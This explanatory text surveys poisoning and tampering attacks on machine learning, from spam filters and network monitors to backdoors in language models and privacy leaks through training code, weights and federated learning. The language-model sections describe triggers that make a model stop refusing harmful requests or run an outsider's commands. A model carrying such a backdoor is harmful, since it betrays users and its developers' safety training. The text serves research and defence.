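Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the word "invoice" appears in 5 of the spam emails and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's raw score is 0.09. An attacker then sends 101 spam emails that contain the word, and the filter's owner adds them to the training set and retrains the filter. The score rises to 0.68. The attacker wrote 1% of the emails in the new training set, but almost two thirds of those that contain "invoice".

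Each word has its own score, so an attacker can put thousands of words in one email and raise all their scores at once. When Nelson and colleagues filled 1% of the training emails with common words from online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The attacker did not need to falsify any labels, since the poisoned emails were spam. However, an administrator might well notice the attack, because poisoned emails making up 2% of the messages contained over six times as many words as all the original emails combined.

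An attacker can also try to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack emails to a mailbox of 5,000 and assumed the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the message. The attack changed the filter's decision on 60% of the messages they targeted, though they tested only 20.

One defence trains small filters with and without each new email and rejects any email that causes many extra mistakes. It caught every email in the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam emails in the test. It could not detect the attack on a single message, because that attack targets an email that has not arrived yet.

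### Network monitors that follow variation

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. Some network operators have used it to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The detector measures the traffic on every link and uses PCA to find a few patterns that account for most of the normal variation. It then subtracts these patterns from each new measurement and raises an alarm if the remainder is large.

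*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed how an attacker can hide a flood from such a detector. In the week before the flood, the attacker sends irregular bursts of extra traffic along the route it will take. Traffic on this route then varies so much that PCA treats the variation as one of the normal patterns. When the flood comes, the detector subtracts most of it as normal.

The timing of the extra traffic matters more than the amount. A constant extra 10 units raises the average but adds no variance. Bursts of 100 units in a tenth of the time intervals raise the average by the same amount and add a variance of 900. The attacker can increase the variance further by adding traffic when the route is already busy.

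Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. An attacker who could see only the current traffic at the point of entry, and who raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, increased this to 28%. An attacker with complete knowledge of the network, including its future traffic, could increase it to 38%, though no real attacker would have this knowledge. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had earlier reported a rise from 4% to 24%, similar to the rise to 28%.

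Patient attackers can do more, since operators retrain these detectors regularly. Rubinstein and colleagues simulated an attacker who increased the traffic on the chosen links by 5% a week. After three weeks, the detector missed half of all floods. Achieving this with a single week of poisoning would have required an increase of about 18%. Before each retraining, the detector removed any traffic it flagged as suspicious, but it rejected only about 5% of the extra traffic. The simulation used artificial data because the real traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work reliably even without an attack.

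Their defence replaces variance with a measure of spread based on medians. A few extreme values can greatly increase variance but hardly affect a median, and the new detector was far less sensitive to poisoning.

### Regression and squared errors

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a drug dose, from a weighted sum of the inputs. Training usually minimizes the sum of the squared errors, so an error ten times as large adds a hundred times as much to that sum. In a support vector machine, C can cap a point's weight because hinge loss grows only in proportion to the error, but squared error has no such cap.

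The position of a false record also matters. Suppose a model predicts y = wx, with both x and y between 0 and 1, and has nine honest records at x = 0.2 and y = 0.2. Training gives w = 1. Adding a false record at x = 0.2 and y = 0 lowers w to 0.9, but putting it at x = 1 and y = 0 instead lowers w to 0.26. Training weights each record by x², so one record at x = 1 counts as much as 25 at x = 0.2. A simple range check would accept either false record because its values are within the permitted range.

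In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues adapted the two-level attack on support vector machines to regression. The attacker can adjust each false record's outcome y as well as its inputs, because y is a number instead of one of two labels. In tests on health, loan and house-price data, their attacks multiplied the model's mean squared error by up to 155.7. In a case study on the blood thinner warfarin, poisoning changed the predicted dose for three quarters of patients by an average of 93%.

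That attack requires the training data, or a similar dataset, and knowledge of the learning algorithm. Jagielski and colleagues also designed a faster attack that needs only general statistics about the data, but it usually did less damage.

Their defence, TRIM, fits a model, sets aside the records with the largest errors, refits the model to the rest, and repeats. It kept the mean squared error within 1% of its value without poisoning. Standard methods for handling outliers did much worse, since they are designed for random errors and an attacker can make false records resemble real ones. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) later introduced an attack that works without access to the model's details, and a defence that worked against this attack and earlier ones in tests on 26 datasets.

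### Neural networks and approximate gradients

To attack a support vector machine, the attacker only has to solve a small set of equations to find the best direction for each change to the poisoned data. For a neural network, the same method needs an unknown for every weight, and a network can have millions or billions of weights. The attacker would have to solve the equations again after every small change. The equations also hold only if training has reached an exact minimum, and developers often stop before that.

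In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González and Wongrassamee (2017) avoid the equations by following the training steps. Each step changes the weights slightly, and the poison affects each change. The attacker works backwards from the final weights and adds up these effects. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the method recovers them by running the training steps in reverse.

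A model with a single weight shows why this works. Suppose the weight should equal the mean of 100 records, and each training step moves it a tenth of the way there. If the attacker increases one record by 1, the fully trained weight increases by 0.01. The last step contributes 0.001 of this increase, the one before it 0.0009, the one before that 0.00081, and so on. The last 20 steps account for 88% of the increase, so an attacker who traces back only those steps still gets a good estimate of which way to move the poison.

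Muñoz-González and Wongrassamee extended the attack to classifiers with more than two classes. They also found that poison made for one learning algorithm can harm others, so an attacker may not need to know which algorithm the developers use.

### Backdoors and correctly labelled poison

Planting a backdoor is easier than making a network inaccurate overall, because the attacker doesn't have to outweigh all the clean data. Hardly any clean image contains the trigger, so the network can learn what the trigger means from the poisoned images alone and still fit the clean ones. Its accuracy on ordinary test images stays about the same.

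In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to recognize US traffic signs and planted a backdoor that made it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign if the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network for a different task. Their scenario assumes that the attacker trains the network for a customer. The same year, Chen, Liu and colleagues considered a weaker attacker, who can only add data and knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. About 50 poisoned images were enough to make their backdoor work more than 90% of the time.

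Many of these poisoned images had false labels, so a careful human reviewer could have found them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues removed this weakness in *Poison Frogs!* (2018). Their attacker chooses an image for the network to misclassify, such as a photograph of a fish that the attacker wants labelled as a dog. The attacker then makes tiny changes to a photograph of a dog until the network represents it internally in nearly the same way as the fish. The changed photograph still looks like a dog to a reviewer, and its label is correct. When the network learns to call this image a dog, it tends to call the fish a dog too.

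A single such image was enough when the developers retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. The attacker knows the other layers, which stay fixed, and can calculate how they will represent every image, so the task resembles poisoning a linear classifier. When the developers trained the whole network, the representations changed during training, and the attack needed around 50 images.

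### Language models and the 250 documents

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller datasets to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can plant a backdoor at either stage.

In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reported the largest experiments on pretraining poisoning up to that time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and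 the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The training text therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured it by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

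Souly and colleagues then tested a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using proportions of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The main exception was that the attack needed more examples when many of them were packed into the same training step. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text to learn the behaviour.

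The extra clean text doesn't weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. It probably also helps the attacker that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Just as the spam filter's attacker wrote most of the emails that contained a given word, the attacker here writes nearly every document that contains the trigger, however much clean text is added.

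However, the German backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data earlier, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern.

### A fixed number and a fixed percentage

Earlier work had usually described pretraining attacks by the percentage of poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, planted backdoors in 2024 by poisoning 0.1% of the data. At the document length that Souly and colleagues used, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for a model trained on 12 billion tokens and about 155,000 for one trained on 260 billion. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage, larger datasets would provide some protection.

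If attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents, whatever the dataset's size, larger datasets help them. Their work stays the same, while developers collect text from more sources, any of which could contain the poison. Inspection also becomes less effective. A reviewer who reads 10,000 random documents out of 10 million has about a 22% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned ones. If the same 250 are among 200 million documents, the chance falls to just over 1%.

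This conclusion is well supported only for simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Producing gibberish is also one of the easiest behaviours to plant and measure. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, and whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that developers do before release. Earlier evidence on survival is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived fine-tuning, but tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but they did not plant those backdoors during pretraining.

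Attackers can avoid this problem by poisoning the fine-tuning data itself. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it usually refused them when a similar phrase replaced the trigger. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. However, an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, and it is less clear how easily an outsider could get it.

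More recent work studies behaviour that could do more harm than gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) study models that act as agents, which use tools and run commands for a user. One of their attacks tries to run an outsider's commands on the user's computer, which is known as remote code execution. They compare poison that states how the model behaves with poison that demonstrates the behaviour, and they also test lower poisoning rates.

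Filtering the data may not be enough to stop such attacks. Souly and colleagues describe a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training text, so a search for suspicious phrases would find nothing.

### How the learners compare

The results below come from different tests and measure different kinds of harm, so they do not rank the learners from weakest to strongest.

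| Learner | Poison | What the adversary knows | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-based detector | 5.5–15.2% of traffic | The exact mean at all times | The detector accepts a chosen attack |
| Spam filter, all mail | 1% of training emails | Common words | 36% of legitimate emails misclassified |
| Spam filter, one message | 300 emails added to 5,000 | 30% of the message's words | Decision changed for 60% of targets |
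| PCA network monitor | 10% more traffic on the affected links | Current traffic at the entry point | Missed floods rise from 3.67% to 28% |
| Linear regression | False records within the normal range | The algorithm, and the training data or similar data | Large changes to most patients' warfarin doses |
| Image classifier, backdoor | About 50 images | Neither the model nor the other data | The trigger works more than 90% of the time |
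| Language model, backdoor | 250 documents | Neither the weights nor the other data | Gibberish after the trigger |

Knowledge is most useful to attackers who have to work against honest data. They need to know where the mean is, when the network is busy or which words a message will contain. The attacks on the spam filter and the network monitor worked better when the attacker knew more. Backdoor attackers need to know much less because they choose the trigger themselves. But they have to get the trigger into the model's input later, whereas a poisoned spam filter blocks legitimate emails without further action by the attacker.

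## Tampering with training code, starting weights and model updates

An attacker who controls the training code, starting weights or model updates has far more freedom than one who can only add records and must rely on someone else's training algorithm to turn them into the desired behaviour. Such an attacker can even steal records without knowing in advance what they contain. For example, training code has to read every private record, so it can also copy some of them into the trained model.

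### Training code that hides records in the model

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, imagined a data owner who runs someone else's training code on a secure machine that can't send anything to the code's author. The owner checks the model's accuracy, then either publishes its weights or lets customers query it. Malicious code can therefore leak the training data only through the model, which must be accurate enough for the owner to accept it.

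If the owner publishes the weights, malicious training code can hide the training data in them. Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit number, and changing the last 16 bits alters its value by less than 1%, which rarely affects a prediction. The code trains the model normally, then overwrites these bits with a compressed copy of the data. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 10 million weights can hold 20 megabytes. The attacker can later read the data back without errors.

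In tests by Song and colleagues, the code could overwrite 18 to 22 bits per weight before accuracy fell noticeably. One model, which sorted newsgroup posts by topic, had 2.6 million weights and could hold 70% of its own training set.

Rounding the weights would erase data stored this way. To avoid this, the code can shape the weights during training by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes. Penalties are common in honest training too, such as the ½‖w‖² term in a support vector machine. A malicious version could minimize

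(ordinary loss) − λ × |correlation between the weights and the secret values|

The secret values might be the brightness of each pixel in some training images, and λ sets how strongly the weights must follow them. The attacker recovers approximate copies of the images by rescaling the finished weights to the range of pixel values. Another penalty stores one bit in the sign of each weight, positive for 1 and negative for 0.

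If the attacker can only query the model, the code can instead generate meaningless images from a formula the attacker also knows and give them labels that encode the secret. In a model that classifies faces as male or female, for instance, "male" could stand for 0 and "female" for 1. The model memorizes these labels along with the real ones. The attacker later generates the same images, submits them to the model and reads the secret from its answers.

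This takes a lot of synthetic data. A 50-by-50-pixel face stored at 4 bits per pixel needs 10,000 synthetic images, so Song and colleagues added 170,000 of them to hide 17 faces. That was three times the number of real training images, so an attentive owner might notice how much longer training took.

| Where the code hid the data | Model | What the attacker recovered | Test accuracy without and with the attack |
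|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | Newsgroup topics | 70% of the training set, exactly | 80.51%, 80.40% |
| Correlation penalty | Gender from faces | 200 faces, with an average pixel error of 15 out of 255 | 97.44%, 97.27% |
| Sign penalty | Gender from faces | 25 faces, with an average error of 0.15 | 97.44%, 97.45% |
| Synthetic records | Gender from faces | 17 faces, with an average error of 11.4 | 97.44%, 96.94% |

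Accuracy sometimes fell further. On CIFAR-10, a correlation penalty strong enough to produce recognizable images reduced it from 92.89% to 91.09%. But an owner who has never trained the model without the penalty has no baseline and could easily accept 91%.

### Shared keys that reveal membership

Storing a whole face takes thousands of bits, but an attacker needs far fewer to learn whether a record they already have was in the training data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved that malicious training code can make a model reveal this almost perfectly while the model generalizes nearly as well as it would have otherwise.

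Their attack works as follows:

1. The author of the code chooses k keys and builds them into the code. Each key defines two scrambling functions, F and G.
2. For every training record with input x, the code makes the model answer the meaningless query F(x) with the random-looking label G(x). It does this once for each key.
3. To test a record later, the attacker calculates its k scrambled queries and submits them to the model.
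4. If all k answers match the expected labels, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Yeom and colleagues measure success by the adversary's advantage, which is the share of members the attack identifies minus the share of non-members it wrongly identifies. Random guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. Their Theorem 4 states that the advantage of this attack is

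1 − μ − 2^(−mk)

Here μ is the probability that a record drawn at random from the population is already in the training set. It is close to zero for data such as X-rays, where the population is much larger than the training set. Each label has m bits, so m = 1 for a model with two classes. The last term is the probability that a non-member passes all k tests by luck. With m = 1 and k = 10, this is 1 in 1,024, so the advantage is about 0.999 if μ is negligible.

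The theorem also limits how much the tampering can harm generalization, which Yeom and colleagues measure as the average gap between the model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. The attack adds at most

k × n × B × 2^(−d) + μ

to the existing limit on this gap, where n is the number of training records, B is the largest possible loss on one record and d is the number of bits in an input. The first term covers the chance that an ordinary input happens to coincide with one of the scrambled queries. With a million records, ten keys, a maximum loss of 1 and inputs of only 100 bits, it is less than 10⁻²².

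The proof assumes that the loss has a maximum, that the input determines the label, and that the original training algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing one record changes the loss only slightly on average. It also assumes that the malicious code can return any program, including one that looks up the scrambled queries in a list. A real attacker would probably have to return an ordinary neural network, which might not be able to memorize so many arbitrary answers.

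Yeom and colleagues therefore trained image classifiers on the real data plus the scrambled records, using three keys. With large enough networks, the advantage was at least 0.9 on all three datasets. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

The MNIST result matters most for privacy evaluation. Many membership attacks exploit overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. The MNIST networks hardly overfitted, and when an ordinary attack of this kind declared an image a member, it was right only 50.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With tampered code, the figure was at least 90%. Good generalization is therefore evidence of privacy only if the training code has not been tampered with. An evaluator without the keys is unlikely to submit the right queries by chance.

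### Code that comes with a language model

Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded language model may also be running its publisher's code. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, looked at the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Nearly half of them required users to run code supplied with the weights.

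In one attack, tampered training code looks for strings that resemble passwords, access keys or phone numbers while the victim fine-tunes a model on private text. The code then trains the model to repeat each string in response to a query that the attacker can work out later. The attacker doesn't need to know the secrets beforehand, only what such secrets usually look like.

Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in three datasets. The secrets made up about 0.37% of the text, similar to the share of sensitive strings in a real collection of emails. The attacker recovered more than 98% of them exactly from a model with 3 billion parameters, and the model's scores on its intended tasks fell by less than 3%. An earlier attack that altered only the weights recovered none. The model's capacity limited the attack. When the secrets made up 0.68% of the text, recovery fell to 67%, though the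 attacker still recovered 85% from a model with 8 billion parameters.

Training with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the influence of any one record, reduced recovery to zero, but it removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also point out that malicious code could turn the protection off.

### Starting weights that make later training leak

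A careful developer might refuse to run a stranger's code but still download their weights. The attacker then cannot interfere with fine-tuning itself, and must alter the weights so that normal training on clean data leaks more than it otherwise would.

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues did this for membership inference in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024). The attacker chooses some target records and trains the model to do unusually badly on them before publishing it. Fine-tuning then corrects the error on targets that are in the victim's data but leaves much of it on the others, which makes it easier to tell members from non-members.

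The method worked well for image models but less well for language models, so Wen and colleagues reversed it by making the language model memorize the targets before release. Fine-tuning then reinforces its memorization of any targets in the victim's data, while the model gradually forgets the others.

The table shows how many real members the attack identified when it was set to mislabel 1% of non-members as members. The language model tests used canaries, which are invented or unusual records that researchers insert into the training data to see whether a model memorizes them.

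| Model and fine-tuning data | Members identified, ordinary weights | Members identified, altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Image model, ImageNet photographs | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Language model, text with personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Medical language model, clinical notes with invented patients | 2.4% | 93.3% |

The altered models remained useful. The image model's accuracy after fine-tuning was 74.79%, compared with 74.95% for the ordinary one, and the altered language models performed no worse than the originals. The attack also exposed records that the attacker had not targeted, identifying about 66% of them in the test with personal details.

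In the test with personal details, each canary appeared ten times in the data. The rates above are for fine-tuning that changes all the weights. Many developers instead use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, the attack on the same language model identified 32.6% of members, up from 2.0% with ordinary weights. With a version of LoRA that also stores the model at 4-bit precision, it identified only 4.9%, up from 1.6%.

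Feng and Tramèr (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, went further and recovered whole training records. Their method relies on a simple property of gradient descent. Take one unit of a network, which computes

h = max(0, w·x + b)

If a record x makes h positive, a training step changes w by cx and b by c, for some number c. Dividing the change in w by the change in b therefore gives x. For example, if x is (0.2, 0.7) and c is −0.1, then w changes by (−0.02, −0.07) and b by −0.1, and dividing gives (0.2, 0.7).

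Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and updates from later records would normally overwrite the trace of the first one. Feng and Tramèr prevent this with a trap that works only once. They choose w and b so that very few records activate the unit, and connect the unit to the output so strongly that the model almost always misclassifies the first record that activates it. The resulting correction is so large that no later record can activate the unit, so the captured record stays in the weights until training ends. The trap fails if the model happens to classify the record correctly, which occurs about 1% of the time with 100 classes.

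Feng and Tramèr used traps of this kind to recover dozens of recognizable images and nearly complete sentences from models that victims had fine-tuned. The attacker had to see the finished weights, and the victim had to fine-tune the whole model. The attack also reduced accuracy much more than the one by Wen and colleagues. On Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 classes, an altered image model scored 82.6%, compared with 95.0% for the original. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could make up for the lost accuracy by starting with a larger model, but a developer who compares several downloads might reject the altered one.

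An attacker who can only query the finished model can still use a simpler trap that responds to one chosen record. This trap revealed with 100% accuracy whether that record was in the fine-tuning data. When the victim used differential privacy, the trap leaked nearly as much as the guarantee allows. Developers sometimes accept a weak guarantee because they expect actual leakage to be far below the limit, but this result shows they cannot count on that if the starting weights come from someone they don't trust.

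Newer attacks recover training text from chat models through ordinary queries. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the attacker publishes a model trained to answer a special instruction by repeating a user request from its training data that begins with a given word. After a developer fine-tunes the model on private data, the same instruction makes it repeat requests from that data. Most requests begin with one of a few words, which the attacker can guess from public datasets.

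The attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private requests word for word, and 94.9% when the attacker knew all the opening words. Some of these requests would have leaked without the tampering. In one comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model, the instruction recovered 9.1% of requests from an ordinary model and 39.6% from an altered one. The attack depends on the developer training the model to predict users' requests as well as the answers. Several popular training tools do this by default, but the developer can change the setting.

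### A dishonest participant in federated learning

Federated learning, in which participants share model updates instead of records, exposes each participant to attacks from other participants and from the server. A dishonest participant sees the shared model and can send false updates. A dishonest server chooses what every participant receives and may see every individual update.

A participant can use false updates to find out whether somebody else has a particular record. Honest training changes the weights to reduce the loss on each record. The attacker does the opposite for the target record x, as *Cronus* (2019) describes, and sends

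θ + γ × (gradient of the loss on x)

where θ stands for the current weights and γ sets the size of the push. This raises the shared model's loss on x.

Suppose one of the 50 hospitals in the pneumonia project has a copy of a patient's X-ray and wants to know whether another hospital treated that patient. It sends a false update that raises the model's loss on the image from 0.5 to 2. If another hospital has the image, that hospital's next honest update will lower the loss again, perhaps to 0.7. If no other hospital has it, the loss will probably stay near 2. The attacker can repeat this every round and check the loss each time.

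*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) tested this attack by measuring the size of the model's gradients on the target records. The false updates made the model respond very differently to members and non-members, which made membership inference easier. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) describes a related attack in which the attacker tries to make the shared model misclassify the target records. If the model keeps classifying a target correctly, an honest participant probably has that record. The attacker also adds updates from correctly labelled records so that the combined update does not stand out.

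The shared model mixes everyone's updates, so the dishonest hospital learns only that some other hospital has the image, and its attack is less accurate. A server can avoid both problems by isolating one participant and sending it a separate model that never includes anyone else's updates. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) also cites evidence that leakage is worse when participants hold different kinds of data, as hospitals usually do.

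### A dishonest server in federated learning

Privacy research on federated learning often assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the agreed procedure but studies everything it receives. Even this server can sometimes reconstruct a record from an update computed on that record alone. It sees the changes to w and b directly, so it can use the same division as Feng and Tramèr. Updates from large batches are safer because many records activate the same unit, and the division then returns a blend of them.

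A malicious server can remove this protection by changing the weights it sends out. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, rescaled the weights so that many units respond to only one record in a batch. The server then divides as before and gets that record exactly. With batches of 100 records, it recovered more than half of the ImageNet photographs without error and more than 65% of the film reviews.

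The server needs a small amount of similar data to set the weights, and the network needs a suitable layer. The server can attack a single participant by sending it altered weights for one round and sending unaltered weights to the rest, so the shared model still improves normally. *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (2022) describes another attack in which the server extracts a single record from a batch of any size.

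Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of many participants' updates, offers some protection. *Robbing the Fed* (2021) notes that people often regard this kind of mixing as the main source of security in federated learning. But Boenisch and colleagues, describing earlier work by Pasquini and colleagues, explain that a server may be able to get around it by sending different weights to different participants.

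Researchers disagree about how serious these attacks are in practice. Boenisch and colleagues call their changes to the weights inconspicuous, and report that the attack works just as well when participants train for several steps before sending an update. In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) argue that no such attack can be both highly effective and hard to detect, especially when participants train for several steps and the network uses common normalization methods. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) leaves malicious servers out of its tests partly because participants can detect altered models.

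A hospital with its own engineers could inspect each model it receives for tampering before training it. A phone user probably can't, and if the company that runs the server also wrote the app, the user has to trust the company to check itself.

### Data order and undetectable backdoors

An attacker who can't change the code, the weights or a single record may still control the order in which training uses the records. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues showed that changing this order alone can slow a neural network's training, ruin its accuracy or plant a backdoor.

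The order of training records can matter even for a model with one weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0, and each step moves it a tenth of the way towards the current record. The data are 20 zeros and 20 ones, so the weight should ideally end at 0.5, their average. If the ones come last, the final weight is 0.88, and if the zeros come last, it is 0.11. Both orders use the same records, so an auditor who examined the dataset would find nothing wrong.

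Testing the finished model may not reveal tampering either. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can find by querying the model. The model behaves normally unless small changes to the input encode a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The proof assumes that nobody can forge such signatures in a reasonable time and that the tester sees only the model's answers.

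A second proof covers testers who can also inspect the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the usual algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof applies only to certain simple networks in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the last one, not to the deep networks developers normally use, in which training changes every layer. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a particular problem about noisy equations.

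## How privacy evaluations assume clean training, and the reasons for it

Privacy evaluations often exclude attackers who could tamper with the training data, code, starting weights or updates. Some papers state this assumption, while others imply it by testing only adversaries who appear after training has finished.

### The membership game

A privacy game specifies what each party does and when. Yeom and colleagues defined a game for membership inference that Salem and colleagues use as the main example in their review. The challenger plays the role of an honest developer.

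| Step | What happens | Clean-training conditions it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The challenger draws n training records at random from a population | Honest data |
| 2 | The challenger flips a fair coin | None |
| 3 | On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set; on tails, they draw one from the population | None |
| 4 | The challenger trains a model on the n records | Honest code, starting weights, randomness and updates |
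| 5 | The adversary receives the model and the record from step 3, and guesses how the coin landed | None |

The adversary also knows the training algorithm, the number of records and what the population looks like, but cannot act before step 5. The result therefore applies to a real model only if steps 1 and 4 describe how its developers made it.

Small changes to the rules can alter what the game measures. In some versions, when the coin lands tails, the challenger only picks records outside the training set. Yeom and colleagues point out that this can give the adversary an advantage that has nothing to do with the model. If half of a population's records are identical, a reasonably large training set will almost certainly contain that record, so under the changed rule it will almost never appear on tails. An adversary who answers "member" whenever it appears will do well without looking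 at the model.

### Advantage and the false-positive rate

An adversary who guesses at random wins the game half the time. The advantage, which Yeom and colleagues use to measure an attack's success, can be calculated from the probability of winning:

advantage = 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1

An attack's advantage is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) gives the example of an attack on 100 members and 100 non-members that identifies every member but wrongly labels 30 non-members as members, so its advantage is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

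Advantage is an average, so it can hide serious harm to a few people. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both are right 50.05% of the time overall, but only the first exposes anyone.

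They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. An attack usually gives each record a score, with higher scores suggesting membership. The evaluator sets a threshold that, say, 0.1% of non-members exceed, then measures what share of members exceed it.

An attack can appear to work by one measure and fail by another. An attack by Yeom and colleagues classifies records with a low loss as members of the training data, since training reduces the loss on the records it uses. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy, and it was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack could identify images that were not in the training data, but at a false-positive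 rate of 0.1% it identified no members.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simple attack fails because some records are easier than others. A model may have a low loss on a typical image it has never seen and a high loss on a strange one it trained on. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, often called LiRA, corrects for this by working out what to expect for each record separately:

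1. The adversary gathers data similar to the real training data and trains many shadow models on random parts of it. Half of them train on the target record and half do not.
2. The adversary notes each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label and converts it to a score, log(p/(1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve, which the raw confidences do not.
3. The adversary fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that did not.
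4. The adversary queries the real model, calculates its score for the record, and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.
5. If this ratio is above a chosen threshold, the adversary declares the record a member.

Suppose the pneumonia model is 98.2% confident about an unusual X-ray, which gives a score of 4. Shadow models trained on the X-ray score 4 on average, and those trained without it score 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The observed score is about 90 times as likely if the X-ray was in the training data as if it was not. For a more typical X-ray, both groups might average about 4, and the same 98.2% confidence would not help determine whether the X-ray was in the training data.

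By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, no test can identify more members at a given false-positive rate than one based on the true likelihood ratio. The attack only approximates that test, because it reduces each model to one number and assumes those numbers follow bell curves.

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models to compare it with earlier attacks. In the original shadow-model attack, from *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), the adversary trains another model to recognize members from the shadow models' outputs.

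| Attack | Members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 | Correct guesses overall, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Original shadow models | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can be too high if members are rare. If 1,000 of a million people are in the training data, the likelihood-ratio attack's CIFAR-10 rates mean it would correctly name 84 members and wrongly name 999 other people. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the attack identified 2.2% of members. In this example, it would name 22 members and about 10 others, so about two-thirds of the people named would be members.

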